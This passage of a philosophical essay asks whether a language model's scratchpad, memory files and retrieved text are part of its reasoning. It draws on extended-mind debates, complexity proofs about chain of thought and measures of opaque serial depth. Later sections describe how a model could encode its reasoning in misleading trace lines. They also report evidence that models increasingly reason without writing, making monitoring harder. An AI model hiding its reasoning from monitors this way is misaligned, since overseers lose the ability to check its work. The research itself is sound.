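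Kaplan counts something as part of a process if changing it alters the process and changing the process alters it, though he doesn't treat failing this test as proof that something isn't a part. Changing gravity alters how people reach for a target, but reaching doesn't alter gravity, so he calls gravity a background condition. He provisionally counts Otto's notebook as a part, because changing an address in it would send Otto somewhere else, and tasks that call on his memory would presumably lead him to rewrite some entries.

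For a scratchpad, the bottom-up direction requires that editing the text change the outcome. Suppose a researcher changes "$50,500" to "$51,500" and lets the model continue. If the model uses the new figure, it will calculate a discount of $1,545 and an amount owed of $49,955, and report an overpayment of $30 instead of $1,000. The top-down direction requires that changing the task, for instance by asking about a supplier with four invoices, change the trace. Nearly every trace will meet this requirement, including one that only reports the reasoning, because the model writes a new trace for each question. Only the bottom-up direction can distinguish a trace that the model uses from one that only reports the reasoning.

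| Item in the invoice case | Does changing the item change the answer? | Does changing the task change the item? |
|---|---|---|
| The subtotal in the trace | Yes, if later passes use it | Yes |
| The summary in the thinking panel | No | Yes |
| The stored 3% note | Yes, if the agent loads it and relies on it | Only if the agent edits the file during the task |
| The ledger database | Yes, if the agent queries it and trusts the result | No, if the agent can only read it |
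| The ledger figure in the model's input | Yes, if later passes use it | Yes, because it depends on the model's query |

Under the test, the ledger, like gravity, is not part of the thinking, but the figure it returned may be. The test also favors memory files that the agent rewrites over those it only reads. That seems a strange distinction, since Otto's notebook entry for the museum would fail the test on any day when he looked up the address and wrote nothing.

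### Whether anyone can intervene on a whole process

Craver's original version also required the part's activity to fall within the space and time that the whole process occupies, but Kaplan left this requirement out. Krickel shows why it matters in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other. Without the requirement, anyone who applies the test commits the fallacy that Adams and Aizawa describe. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, including Kaplan, accept the correction in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (2022).

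It is less clear that a scratchpad meets this requirement. Krickel's example is an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues in which people copied a pattern of colored blocks on a screen, repeatedly looking back at the pattern instead of memorizing it. Someone could say that the copying stops whenever the eyes move, so the eye movements are not part of it. Krickel finds this very odd, partly because eye movements have no clear beginnings and ends. A model's forward passes do have clear beginnings and ends, so someone could consistently hold that its deliberation stops and restarts at every token.

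When people in the block experiment had to keep their gaze fixed, the task took about three times as long, and Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are part of the cognitive process. In *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, Baumgartner and Wilutzky make the more general objection that nobody can carry out the top-down half of his test. A whole process cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes, so anything a researcher does to the whole also acts directly on a part, which an ideal intervention must not do. Taken strictly, the test implies that cognitive processes have no parts, even in the brain.

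James Woodward, whose theory of causation supplied the idea of an ideal intervention, has since relaxed the definition so that an intervention may act on a whole and its underlying parts together. Baumgartner and Wilutzky think this makes the test circular, because a researcher must already know what the underlying parts are to tell which interventions the definition permits. The results would also be ambiguous, because if a new question changes both the model's deliberation and its trace, the trace may be part of the deliberation, or the question may have affected two separate things. They conclude that experiments can rule something out as a part but can never establish that it is one. The final choice depends on virtues such as explanatory power and simplicity, which may favor different answers.

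Krickel avoids the impossible intervention by dividing the process into phases. On her account, something within a process is part of its mechanism if an earlier phase causes it and it causes a later phase. Researchers can test both links with ordinary causal experiments. This approach suits language models because their passes occur in a strict order. A researcher could alter the network's internal values while it adds the invoices and see whether the subtotal changes, then alter the subtotal and see whether the answer changes.

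Gillett and colleagues also deny that a top-down intervention has to act on the whole process at once. They treat mutual manipulability as a standard of evidence that scientists use, and don't address what makes something a part. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* instead argues that continuous two-way causation in a dynamic system can itself be a form of constitution. It is uncertain whether this argument covers a model and its trace, because they take turns influencing each other, one token at a time.

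Krickel thinks the test lets in too much even with her repair. Arm movements pass it in the block experiment, because people need their arms to move the blocks, but nobody would take this as evidence that cognition extends beyond the brain. The agent's request to the ledger is similar. It changes with the task, and altering it can change the answer, yet it looks more like an action than a thought. Krickel therefore adds a condition to separate the cognitive parts of a behavior from the rest.

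### What editing the subtotal could show

Suppose a researcher changes the subtotal to $51,500 and the agent reports an overpayment of $30. If the coupling objection holds and no version of mutual manipulability answers it, she has learned only that this line of the trace affected the answer and was more than a report. Repeating the experiment won't tell her whether the line was part of the reasoning or an aid to it. If the answer stays at $1,000, that doesn't prove that the line was only a report, because the model may have detected the error and added the invoices again.

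If Krickel's version of the test works and the deliberation includes the intervals between passes, the researcher can conclude more from the $30 answer. Together with evidence that earlier passes produced the subtotal, it would show that the subtotal was part of the process that led to the answer. She would still need a mark of the cognitive to call that process thinking. She also couldn't assume that the subtotal affected the network only through its meaning to an accountant, since rows of meaningless dots can improve a model's answers too.

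## Criteria for cognitive integration, applied to a language model

In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) gives an account he calls cognitive integration, on which a single process can include neural activity, bodily movement and marks on a page. He argues that people grow up surrounded by writing, numerals and diagrams, and that learning to use them changes what their brains can do. He therefore rejects the starting point of the coupling objection, which is that a thinker is already complete before a tool is added and the question is whether the thinking has spread into the tool.

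The account rests partly on what the philosopher Mark Rowlands called the manipulation thesis, which is that a person's handling of things in the environment can be part of a cognitive process. For instance, when someone multiplies on paper, writing down the digits is one of the steps of the multiplication. In Otto's case, Menary cares less about the notebook than about Otto's ability to write sentences down and find them again, which Otto could also use in another medium.

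Menary argues that some processes spanning brain, body and surroundings are themselves cognitive processes. He says he never argued that an object is part of someone because it affects them. He compares his view with dynamical modelling, in which scientists explain what a system does by how its components coordinate. To decide whether a particular component belongs to the system, he wants an account of how the components work together to produce the system's behavior, perhaps with a history of how the system evolved or developed.

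This avoids the fallacy because he doesn't infer the identity from a causal link, but the identity still needs support. Menary treats whether such integrated systems exist as an open empirical question, and Adams and Aizawa could accept every fact about how Otto's writing and his brain coordinate and still hold that the remembering happens in his brain.

Menary's starting point fits a language model at least as well as it fits a person. Babies have some capacities before they can read, whereas a language model gets its abilities from training on text, and developers also train many models to write out steps before they answer. The model was not already a finished reasoner when it began using a scratchpad. Writing "$50,500" and rereading it would count as manipulation in Rowlands's sense if adding tokens to a history can stand in for bodily movement. However, this argument supports the practice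 of writing steps in general and doesn't show that any particular line of a trace contributed to the answer. The same training also produced the network's ability to read the user's question.

### Degrees of integration

Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, asks how closely a person and a tool work together. He builds on John Sutton's complementarity principle, which holds that external resources need not resemble inner ones and are often useful because they differ. On this view, Rupert's point that notebooks don't show the interference found in human memory is no objection, because a notebook is more useful when new entries don't blur the old ones. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe an agent's memory store as turning the problem of recalling something into the easier problem of finding and recognizing it.

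Under Sutton's principle, not everything that complements the brain is part of the mind, because that would include far too much. Heersmink instead describes eight dimensions of the relationship between a person and an artifact, each a matter of degree.

The first criterion is the flow of information. Information flows one way from a road sign to a driver. It flows both ways between a shopper and a shopping list, which the shopper writes and later reads. The flow is reciprocal when someone drafts a paper, because each passage affects what the writer puts down next. Heersmink considers reciprocal flow the most closely integrated of the three. The flow in a trace is also reciprocal, since the model calculates the discount from the subtotal it has just written.

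Reliability is how dependably the user can access the information, and durability is how long the relationship lasts. A shopping list is usually used once, while Otto keeps his notebook for years. Trust can be implicit or come from a deliberate check. People usually trust their own notes without checking them, partly because they assume that nobody has altered them. Heersmink mentions an Australian television commercial in which a child at home adds items to a smartphone shopping list while a parent is out shopping with it. The same could happen to an agent whose memory file other people can edit.

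Two further dimensions concern ease of use. A tool has procedural transparency if its user can operate it without thinking about it, and informational transparency if its content is easy to understand. An abacus has both for an experienced user but may have neither for a beginner. The last two dimensions are individualization and transformation. Individualization is how far the tool has been tailored to its user, and transformation is how far the tool and user have changed each other. For example, learning arithmetic on paper changes people so that they can eventually do some of it in their heads.

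Heersmink does not treat these dimensions as necessary and sufficient conditions, and he expects a gray area between tools that merely support thinking and tools that are part of it. He also declines to rank the dimensions, although Robert Clowes had suggested that trust and transparency matter most for external memory. The scheme is therefore useful for comparing the scratchpad with the ledger, but it does not settle the dispute with Adams and Aizawa.

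### Accounts that draw a line

In *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, Palermos (2013) proposes that an external resource is part of a cognitive system if and only if it and the person continuously affect each other. He argues that this condition answers both the coupling objection and "cognitive bloat", the worry that the mind would include too many things. The condition excludes shopping lists and directory services, so it avoids Rupert's problem with directory assistance.

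A scratchpad has the right kind of loop if an exchange that proceeds one token at a time counts as continuous. A memory file that the agent only reads lacks such a loop, as does a single ledger query. A series of queries might come closer if each depended on the previous result, because the agent would then be influencing what came back.

In *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind* (2009), Rupert counts a mechanism as part of a cognitive system if it belongs to a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that work together, in varying combinations, on many kinds of task. A person's memory, vision and grasp of language belong to such a set. A calculator helps with one kind of task and is then put away, so it is a tool that the system uses. Rupert concludes that human cognition, as far as we know, takes place within the organism.

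Rupert's account concerns the mechanism that produces momentary patterns of brain activity, so "$50,500" need not be ruled out for being short-lived. The comparable mechanism here is the loop that adds tokens to the history and feeds them back to the model. That loop runs whenever a model produces more than one token, whatever the task, and it lasts as long as the model is in service. It therefore has about as good a claim to be part of the system as a layer of the network does. The ledger contributes only to questions about payments, so its claim is weaker. A memory file falls in between, depending on how many of the agent's tasks draw on it.

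Kim Sterelny accepts that people depend heavily on their surroundings to think, but he thinks "scaffolding" is usually a better description than "extended mind". He compares thinking with digestion. Humans have cooked for so long that our teeth and guts now depend on it, yet we don't count a saucepan as part of the digestive system. Sterelny sees a case like Otto's as an unusual extreme among the many ways people arrange their environment to help them think.

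A resource's place on Sterelny's scale depends on trust, whether people share the resource, and how closely it and its user have adapted to each other. Heersmink says that most books in Sterelny's professional library are interchangeable with other copies. Some are individualized because they contain his underlining and comments, but Sterelny's working habits have not changed to suit those particular books. If they had, the books would be "entrenched", as a Locke scholar's annotated copies of Locke might be.

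The company ledger is clearly scaffolding, because many people rely on it and nobody has adapted it to this agent. The discount note is individualized but not entrenched, because it suits the agent's work but the model's weights have not changed to suit it. The habit of writing out steps may be entrenched, at least in models whose training rewarded it, but no single trace is entrenched.

### A model with a searchable store of Clark's writings

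Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, examined these questions with Digital Andy, a working system that answers questions about the philosophy of Andy Clark, who invented Otto.

They collected 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, and divided the text into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. A separate model converted each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a user asks a question, an application converts it in the same way and finds the 20 closest paragraphs or the five closest sections. It then sends GPT-3.5 a prompt containing these passages, the question, and an instruction to use the passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike the further training that an earlier project had used to make GPT-3 answer like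 the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

In December 2023, the researchers put 20 questions to the model in four conditions. In three of them, they prompted it to impersonate Clark. The application retrieved paragraphs in one of these, sections in another and nothing in the third. In the fourth condition, there was also no retrieval, and they told the model only that it was a helpful assistant.

Without retrieval, the model prompted as a helpful assistant did not recognize "wideware", a term from Clark's work, and answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origin of the name. With retrieval, it answered both correctly. Searching by paragraph and searching by section worked about equally well on the 20 questions. On a further question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only the paragraph search found the passage that mentions her, probably because the numbers that represent a long section don't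 capture its small details well.

The model did surprisingly well when it had no retrieved text and the researchers merely told it to impersonate Clark. It got wideware and Otto right, and some of its answers were nearly as good as Digital Andy's. The comparison was informal, since the researchers took one answer per question and judged the quality themselves, but it still showed that the model had learned a good deal about Clark's work in training.

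### When the model already knows the answer

This result creates what Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem. Otto needs his notebook because the museum's address isn't in his memory, but much of what Digital Andy retrieves is already in the model's weights. If the model could answer without the store, the store is less clearly part of how it answers.

They respond by giving Inga a notebook. She remembers where the museum is, but suppose she looks it up anyway and acts on what she reads. The entry then guides her as Otto's guides him, and it doesn't seem to matter that she could have relied on memory. Similarly, many people who could multiply 777 by 999 in their heads use paper instead. If working on paper is ever extended thinking, it still is when the person could have used another method.

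The answer works only if the retrieved text has an effect. If Inga read the entry, disregarded it and went by memory, the notebook would have played no part. Smart and colleagues have two reasons to think that Digital Andy used what it received. It occasionally mentioned the retrieved information, despite an instruction not to. It also connected the "Dark Room Problem" with predictive processing, the theory of the brain to which the problem belongs in Clark's work, and the model failed to do this without retrieval. Neither observation shows how much the store contributed to a given answer. Editing the retrieved passages, as in the invoice twin case, would be a better test.

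They also point out that the problem comes from choosing a well-known philosopher. It wouldn't arise with unpublished material. The supplier's 3% discount is presumably private, so the agent in the invoice example has no learned version of it to use. But the network might be able to compute the subtotal, a sum of three numbers, without writing anything down.

### Who starts the search

Their verdict depends on the second difficulty, the agency problem. When Otto wants to go to the museum, he opens the notebook himself. In Digital Andy, the application, not the model, runs the search, chooses the passages and writes them into the prompt. Smart and colleagues consider a helper, George, who looks things up for Otto. If George responds to Otto's requests, or watches Otto and anticipates what he needs, Otto might still count as the person whose mind is extended. But Digital Andy's model makes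 no requests, and the application does not monitor it.

They add that all the processing begins and ends with the application, which takes the question, runs the search, calls the model and displays the answer. The model could just as well be called an extension of the application as the reverse. They conclude that Digital Andy "fails to make the grade" as an extended AI system. According to a footnote, the authors did not all agree on how important the agency problem is or what follows from it, and the text gives the lead author's view.

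Smart and colleagues also count it against Digital Andy that the search affects the model only through the application. This objection is too broad, because software also selects each token in a model's own scratchpad and adds it to the history. If that kind of mediation disqualified a resource, nothing a model writes could be part of its reasoning. The more plausible objection is that nothing the model did led to the search.

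That complaint does not apply when the model starts the retrieval. Smart and colleagues discuss "active" retrieval, in which a model answers from its weights when it is likely to do well and queries the store otherwise. This also helps with redundancy, because the model uses the store mainly when its weights are not enough. They also mention models that can search the web without an explicit instruction.

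These designs differ in how much the model contributes. In the active retrieval they describe, the model makes a first attempt, and other code starts a search if the probability the model assigned to a token is below a threshold. The invoice agent writes out a request for the ledger, including what to look for. That is closer to Otto reaching for his notebook, even though the harness carries out the request.

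### What philosophers count as the agent

The verdict also depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. Smart and colleagues introduce the name to refer to the model combined with the retrieved text, but use it for the model alone when they discuss agency.

Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. A conversation may run on several machines, each of which may handle many conversations at once. The blog post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart even though computers around the world implement it.

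*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers's definition of this entity, which Chalmers calls a thread. A thread is a series of running instances in which each receives the conversational history of the one before. The definition gives written text an unusually important role, because a later instance continues an earlier one by receiving that history. A memory file passes on much less. An agent that loads the 3% note receives only one fact from last week's conversation, so by this definition it isn't a continuation of the agent that wrote the note.

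Chalmers says that threads have quasi-beliefs, meaning that we can interpret their behavior as if they believed something. He does not claim that they have beliefs in the full sense, and he admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has quasi-beliefs. An agent that always applies the discount quasi-believes in it wherever the figure is stored, so we can't use quasi-belief to decide whether the file is part of the agent.

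In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) favor a narrower candidate, the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation. They emphasize the cached values that link each forward pass to later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such connections to earlier positions. Some of these connections carry something like an intention. When asked for a line rhyming with "grab it", a Claude model activated a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the line, and that representation shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

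Beckmann and Butlin use this evidence against Jonathan Birch, who argues that the transcript and the shared weights are too weak a connection to sustain a lasting mind, and that the persisting conversational partner is an illusion. The evidence shows that the model carries more information from one step to the next than a reader can see in the transcript. But they acknowledge that the model usually rebuilds its cache from the transcript when a conversation moves to another server. On their view, the text therefore remains essential to continuity, as long as the weights stay the same.

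The two views differ when a conversation changes models. Suppose one model writes "$50,500" and the harness hands the conversation to another, which calculates the discount. On Chalmers's view, the thread continues, so the subtotal is still the agent's own earlier work. For Beckmann and Butlin, the second model builds its own internal values from the transcript, and the conversation now contains a second mind. The subtotal reaches that mind from outside, much as a user's message would. Congdon objects that alternating between models at every token would probably still produce coherent text, which makes it hard to say where any such entity begins or ends. He suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens.

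### The agency problem under each definition

If the agent is the network, the agency problem is as serious as Smart and colleagues say, because the network did nothing to cause the search. Letting the model request searches largely removes the problem, since the network's output then determines whether a search happens and what it looks for.

If the agent is the running instance with its context, Digital Andy meets the criteria even less well in one respect. The application finishes searching before it sends the prompt, so the instance that answers does not yet exist during the search. The retrieved paragraphs are in its context from the start, but the agent did not retrieve them. The invoice agent, however, is already running when it queries the ledger, so the same instance can request the figure and use it.

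If the agent is the whole system, the application is part of the agent, so the agent searched its own store and the agency problem disappears. But the claim that the agent has been extended becomes much less interesting, because the store is then just the system's memory, as Inga's memory is hers. *Memory in the Loop* takes this approach, treating the loop that calls the model as the agent. It compares a store inside the agent's own process, which takes about 100 microseconds to consult, with one across a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds. According to the paper, if the store the loop consults is fast enough, it moves "from a database the agent connects to, into memory the agent has".

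GPT-3.5 could also be seen as the outside resource, and the application as the agent consulting it. Smart and colleagues saw nothing in the flow of information to rule this out. *Context Engineering* (2026) similarly describes the agent as software that calls a language model as an external service, and notes that a developer can replace the model while the agent's tools, memory and policies persist. This view fits Smart and colleagues' system quite well, because the application controls every step, but it fits the invoice agent less well, because the model there chooses which tool to call and when to stop.

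So observing the software alone can't settle the agency problem. Two people may agree on every step and still disagree about whether Digital Andy retrieved the passages or was handed them, only because they disagree about whether the application belongs to Digital Andy.

### The invoice example

The table applies the criteria to the three items in the invoice example. It treats the network as one partner and the written item as the other, because the wider definitions of the agent would already include some of the items.

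| Criterion | Subtotal in the scratchpad | 3% note in the memory file | Ledger query and its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (Menary) | Yes, the model writes it and works from it | Yes if the model writes or edits the note; weaker if it only reads it | Limited: the model chooses the query but can't change the ledger |
| Information flow (Heersmink) | Reciprocal | One-way during this task; two-way overall if the model wrote the note | Request and reply; closer to reciprocal over several linked queries |
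| Reliability | High while it stays in the context window | High if the harness loads it; lower if the model must ask for it | Depends on access to the ledger and a well-formed query |
| Durability | Usually one task | Many sessions | Repeated use of the ledger, brief use of each figure |
| Grounds for trust | The model has just written it | Its own or a user's earlier note, which others may have edited | A record on which the whole company relies |
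| Procedural transparency | High, since no request is needed | High if loaded automatically | Lower, since the model must compose a request |
| Informational transparency | High | High if the note is clear | High if the ledger labels its figures clearly |
| Individual fit | Made for this task | Made for this user's suppliers | Low |
| Mutual change | The text and the activations change each other; the weights stay fixed | The model may edit the file; the weights stay fixed | Very little |
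| Continuous two-way influence (Palermos) | Yes, if taking turns counts | No, if the model only reads it | No, for a single query |
| Part of a lasting, general system (Rupert) | The loop that writes and rereads tokens qualifies | Possibly, if many tasks use the file | No |
| Entrenched or scaffolding (Sterelny) | The practice may be entrenched; this line is not | Individualized scaffolding | Shared scaffolding |
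| The model starts the retrieval (Smart and colleagues) | Its own output creates the text, and no search is needed | No if the harness loads it; yes if the model requests it | Yes |

The entries for trust give only the reasons a model might have for relying on each item, not whether it does.

The subtotal does best on most rows, with durability the main exception. The ledger does worst, even though its query meets the condition that Digital Andy failed. Apparently, starting a search is not enough to make the thing searched part of the searcher. Palermos concludes the same about people who call directory services.

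The memory note can't do well on every row at once. Loading it automatically makes it constantly available, but the harness then starts the retrieval, as Digital Andy's application did. If the model has to request the file, it starts the retrieval itself but may not always do so. Otto has both advantages because he habitually reaches for his notebook. A model could match him if training had made it request the file whenever a question required it.

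This conflict is a reason not to let the agency problem alone decide the matter. A developer could change a setting in the harness so that the file loads automatically instead of when the invoice agent requests it. The model would receive the same note, apply the same 3% and report the same $1,000. On the strictest reading of the agency problem, the note would change from a candidate part of the agent's memory to something the agent was given, even though the calculation that used it stayed the same.

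## Proofs and measurements of how much reasoning must be written down

The redundancy problem that Smart and colleagues found in Digital Andy affects scratchpads too. A network that can add three invoices in a single forward pass doesn't need to write "$50,500", and if it does, the figure may have no effect. But theorists have proved that a network of a given kind can't solve some longer problems in one pass, whatever its training, so it has to write something down.

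### Why a forward pass allows only so many steps in a row

Most language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of their input in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. At each token's position, a layer combines values that the layer below computed at that position and at earlier ones. A step that depends on another step's result generally has to happen in a higher layer, so in a network with 80 layers, a chain of dependent steps can span at most 80 layers. A longer input adds positions that the network can process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

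The cache of earlier values doesn't lengthen the chain, because results still move only upward through the layers. When a later pass looks back at an earlier token, its 50th layer reads what the 49th layer produced there. Only the token chosen by the selection rule returns from the top of the stack to the bottom. The network can then start again at the first layer with a result that took all 80 layers to compute. After 100 written tokens, the chain can be roughly 8,000 layers long.

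Beckmann and Butlin are right that the cache carries far more information between passes than the transcript does. But any result that needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform in one pass must depend on an earlier result that passed through a token, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits.

### Following five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a prompt lists a series of swaps and asks for the final order. The model can write a line after each swap:

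| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Places 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| Places 1 and 5 | A E D C B |

The model needs only the previous line and the next swap to write each line, so the four-thousandth line is no harder to write than the fourth. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a single token could record any of them.

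Without the lines, the network has to follow the whole series in one pass. If it handled one swap per layer, an 80-layer network could follow at most 80 swaps. It can follow far more by combining neighboring swaps before it knows where any cup is. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 5 always moves the cup in place 1 to place 5, the cup in place 2 to place 1, and the cup in place 5 to place 2. The network could work out the combined effect of every pair of swaps at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. A series of 1,000 swaps takes 10 such rounds, and a million takes 20. Boman cites research in which transformers did learn shallow shortcuts to step-by-step processes.

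Even so, a longer series needs more rounds, while the number of layers stays the same. With four cups, a cleverer method can handle every length using a fixed number of layers. Theorists who study circuits widely conjecture that no such method exists for five cups, and they have proved this under one realistic assumption about how a transformer stores numbers.

### The theorems

Both main sets of results compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from its input to its output. Three classes of problem matter here:

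- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, if each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which report whether most of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The cup problem is among the hardest in this class.

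Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, consider transformers with a fixed number of layers that round the result of each arithmetic operation to a fixed number of bits. They included the rounding because real models run on 16- or 32-bit numbers. They prove that without written steps such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰. The five-cup problem has been proven to be outside AC⁰, so no such transformer can follow the cups through series of every length without writing steps down.

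They also prove that writing enough steps removes the limit. With *T* written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve, provided that the list of numbers representing each token can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Roughly, each token can record one gate's output for later passes to look up. Tracking the cups needs a number of steps proportional to the number of swaps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer still can't solve problems outside AC⁰.

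Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, allow more precise numbers. The number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the total number of tokens, which is just enough to keep track of positions. Earlier work had placed such transformers in TC⁰ when they write nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) written steps on an input of length *n*, and they prove:

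TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ T̃IME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²)

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, one step at a time. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems it can solve within a given amount of time or memory, up to a constant factor. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are also ignored.

The first inclusion means that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. Each token records what the machine wrote, which way it moved along its tapes and what state it entered. The trace never contains a full copy of the tapes, so to find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer's next pass adds up the earlier movements and looks back for what the machine last wrote there. The other inclusions limit what the transformer can compute, because a Turing machine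 with enough time or memory can simulate it.

The consequences depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input:

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems that need no more than logarithmic memory; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where these steps would help |
| Proportional to *n* | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups, with context-sensitive languages as an upper limit |
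| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which are those that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results need three idealizations. Each attention head, a component that reads from other positions, must give equal weight to every position it doesn't ignore. A head also can't read from its own position. Finally, each layer must be able to select part of its input before rescaling the values, a slight generalization of standard designs. The upper limits hold without these idealizations. But this version of the result also needs the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different to show that the network can't solve the cup problem without written steps.

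The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results put transformers without written steps inside the complexity class TC⁰, and that transformers with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine. Some researchers have also calculated the minimum number of written steps a transformer needs for particular algorithmic problems.

Li and colleagues tested whether the theory predicts what transformers learn. They trained transformers of different depths on modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, and on three tasks that theorists believe must be done in sequence: combining permutations (the general form of the cup problem), squaring a number repeatedly, and computing a circuit's output. Shallow networks could learn the three sequential tasks when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps each task either needed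 a very deep network or could not be learned at all.

### What the written steps have to carry

The upper limits matter most for interpreting traces because they hold for every possible setting of the weights. If a model reliably follows series of swaps too long for its forward pass, information about the cups must have gone through the tokens it wrote. The positive results are weaker evidence about any actual model because they show only that suitable weights exist. As Boman points out, what an architecture can do doesn't establish what a trained model has learned.

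These proofs hold even if the written words don't have their ordinary meanings. Suppose a model has learned a private code with a different everyday word for each of the 120 orders of the cups, so that "Tuesday" stands for B A C D E. It could follow the swaps just as well by writing these words. The code could even use the 120 orders themselves, shuffled, so that the model wrote "D C E A B" whenever the cups stood at B A C D E. Every line would then look like an ordinary record of the cups but give the wrong order, and the model could still get the final answer right.

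The proofs also don't identify which tokens the answer depends on. A model could write a long, sensible trace in which only a few lines affect the answer. Li and colleagues mention earlier findings that models improved even when the worked examples in their prompts contained incorrect reasoning steps. This suggests some of the benefit comes from writing out steps, regardless of their content.

The redundancy objection fails for long enough problems, because the proofs show that the network cannot reach the answer without its trace. The proofs are weaker against the coupling objection, because something can be necessary to a process without being part of it. A defender of the scratchpad can reply that each cup line holds an intermediate result that the next step transforms, which would at least make the lines part of the computation.

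### Tokens that carry nothing

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's experiment with rows of dots is consistent with this account, because the dots gave the network more parallel computation rather than longer chains of steps. If a model will write 100 dots whatever the question is, software could put them into the input in advance, and the network could process them all in parallel. The dots carry no result from the top of the stack of layers back to the bottom, because they are the same for every question.

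The network gains more positions to work in. This helps with problems that require many independent checks, such as searching a list for three numbers that add up to zero. No check depends on another, so each dot's position can handle some of them. If the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ is correct, filler would not solve the cup problem for series of every length, because each swap acts on the result of the previous one.

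This result means that when deleting a trace lowers accuracy, the model may have needed the trace's content or only its length. Boman proposes including an irrelevant trace of the same length, which helps to separate these explanations. If the model answers as well with the irrelevant trace as with the real one, it probably didn't need the real trace's content.

### Opaque serial depth

The theorems concern what happens as problems grow without limit, but an engineer comparing two particular models needs a number. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes measuring the longest chain of computation a model can perform between one piece of readable text and the next.

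The definition treats the model as a large circuit and marks some of its nodes as readable, including the overall input and output. Each readable node *u* is then some function *f*ᵤ of the readable nodes that feed into it, and:

opaque serial depth = the maximum, over all readable nodes *u*, of the depth of *f*ᵤ

In an ordinary language model, every written token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. It stays the same whether the model writes 10 tokens or 10,000. If the model instead ran many passes without writing readable tokens between them, the depth would grow with every pass.

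A text diffusion model drafts a whole stretch of text and revises it over several rounds, so its calculated depth depends heavily on whether the drafts between rounds are marked as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the depth of one such model at an input length of 256,000 tokens. If the drafts are marked as readable, the upper bound is 23,571 sequential operations, 11% more than the 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, an ordinary model that writes one token after another. If they aren't, the depth is roughly multiplied by the number of rounds. The calculation allows for up to 48 rounds, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

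Under the main definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), some diffusion models count as having readable intermediate text, even though their reasoning will probably be harder to follow than an ordinary trace. The paper also discusses a stricter alternative that would classify diffusion models as opaque, along with COCONUT, a design that feeds a list of internal values back into the network instead of a word. But this alternative would still assign low opaque depth to "abstract" chains of thought, in which a model writes separate symbols that don't correspond to any natural language and that no reader could follow.

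So the measure puts an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do without text. It also puts an upper limit on how much of the reasoning a reader would miss, but only if the text is honest and legible. The model that uses everyday words as a code for the cups would have the same low score as one that writes the orders out plainly.

### How much current models do without writing

The depth of a pass sets an upper limit on unwritten reasoning, but a trained model may fall far below it. To measure what models can actually do, researchers prevent them from writing any working and test how hard a problem they can solve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has done this with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a person would take to solve them.

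*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in its December results, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No previously tested model had managed more than about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate the difficulty of the problems, not how long the models took. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties overseers rely on are weakening, and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

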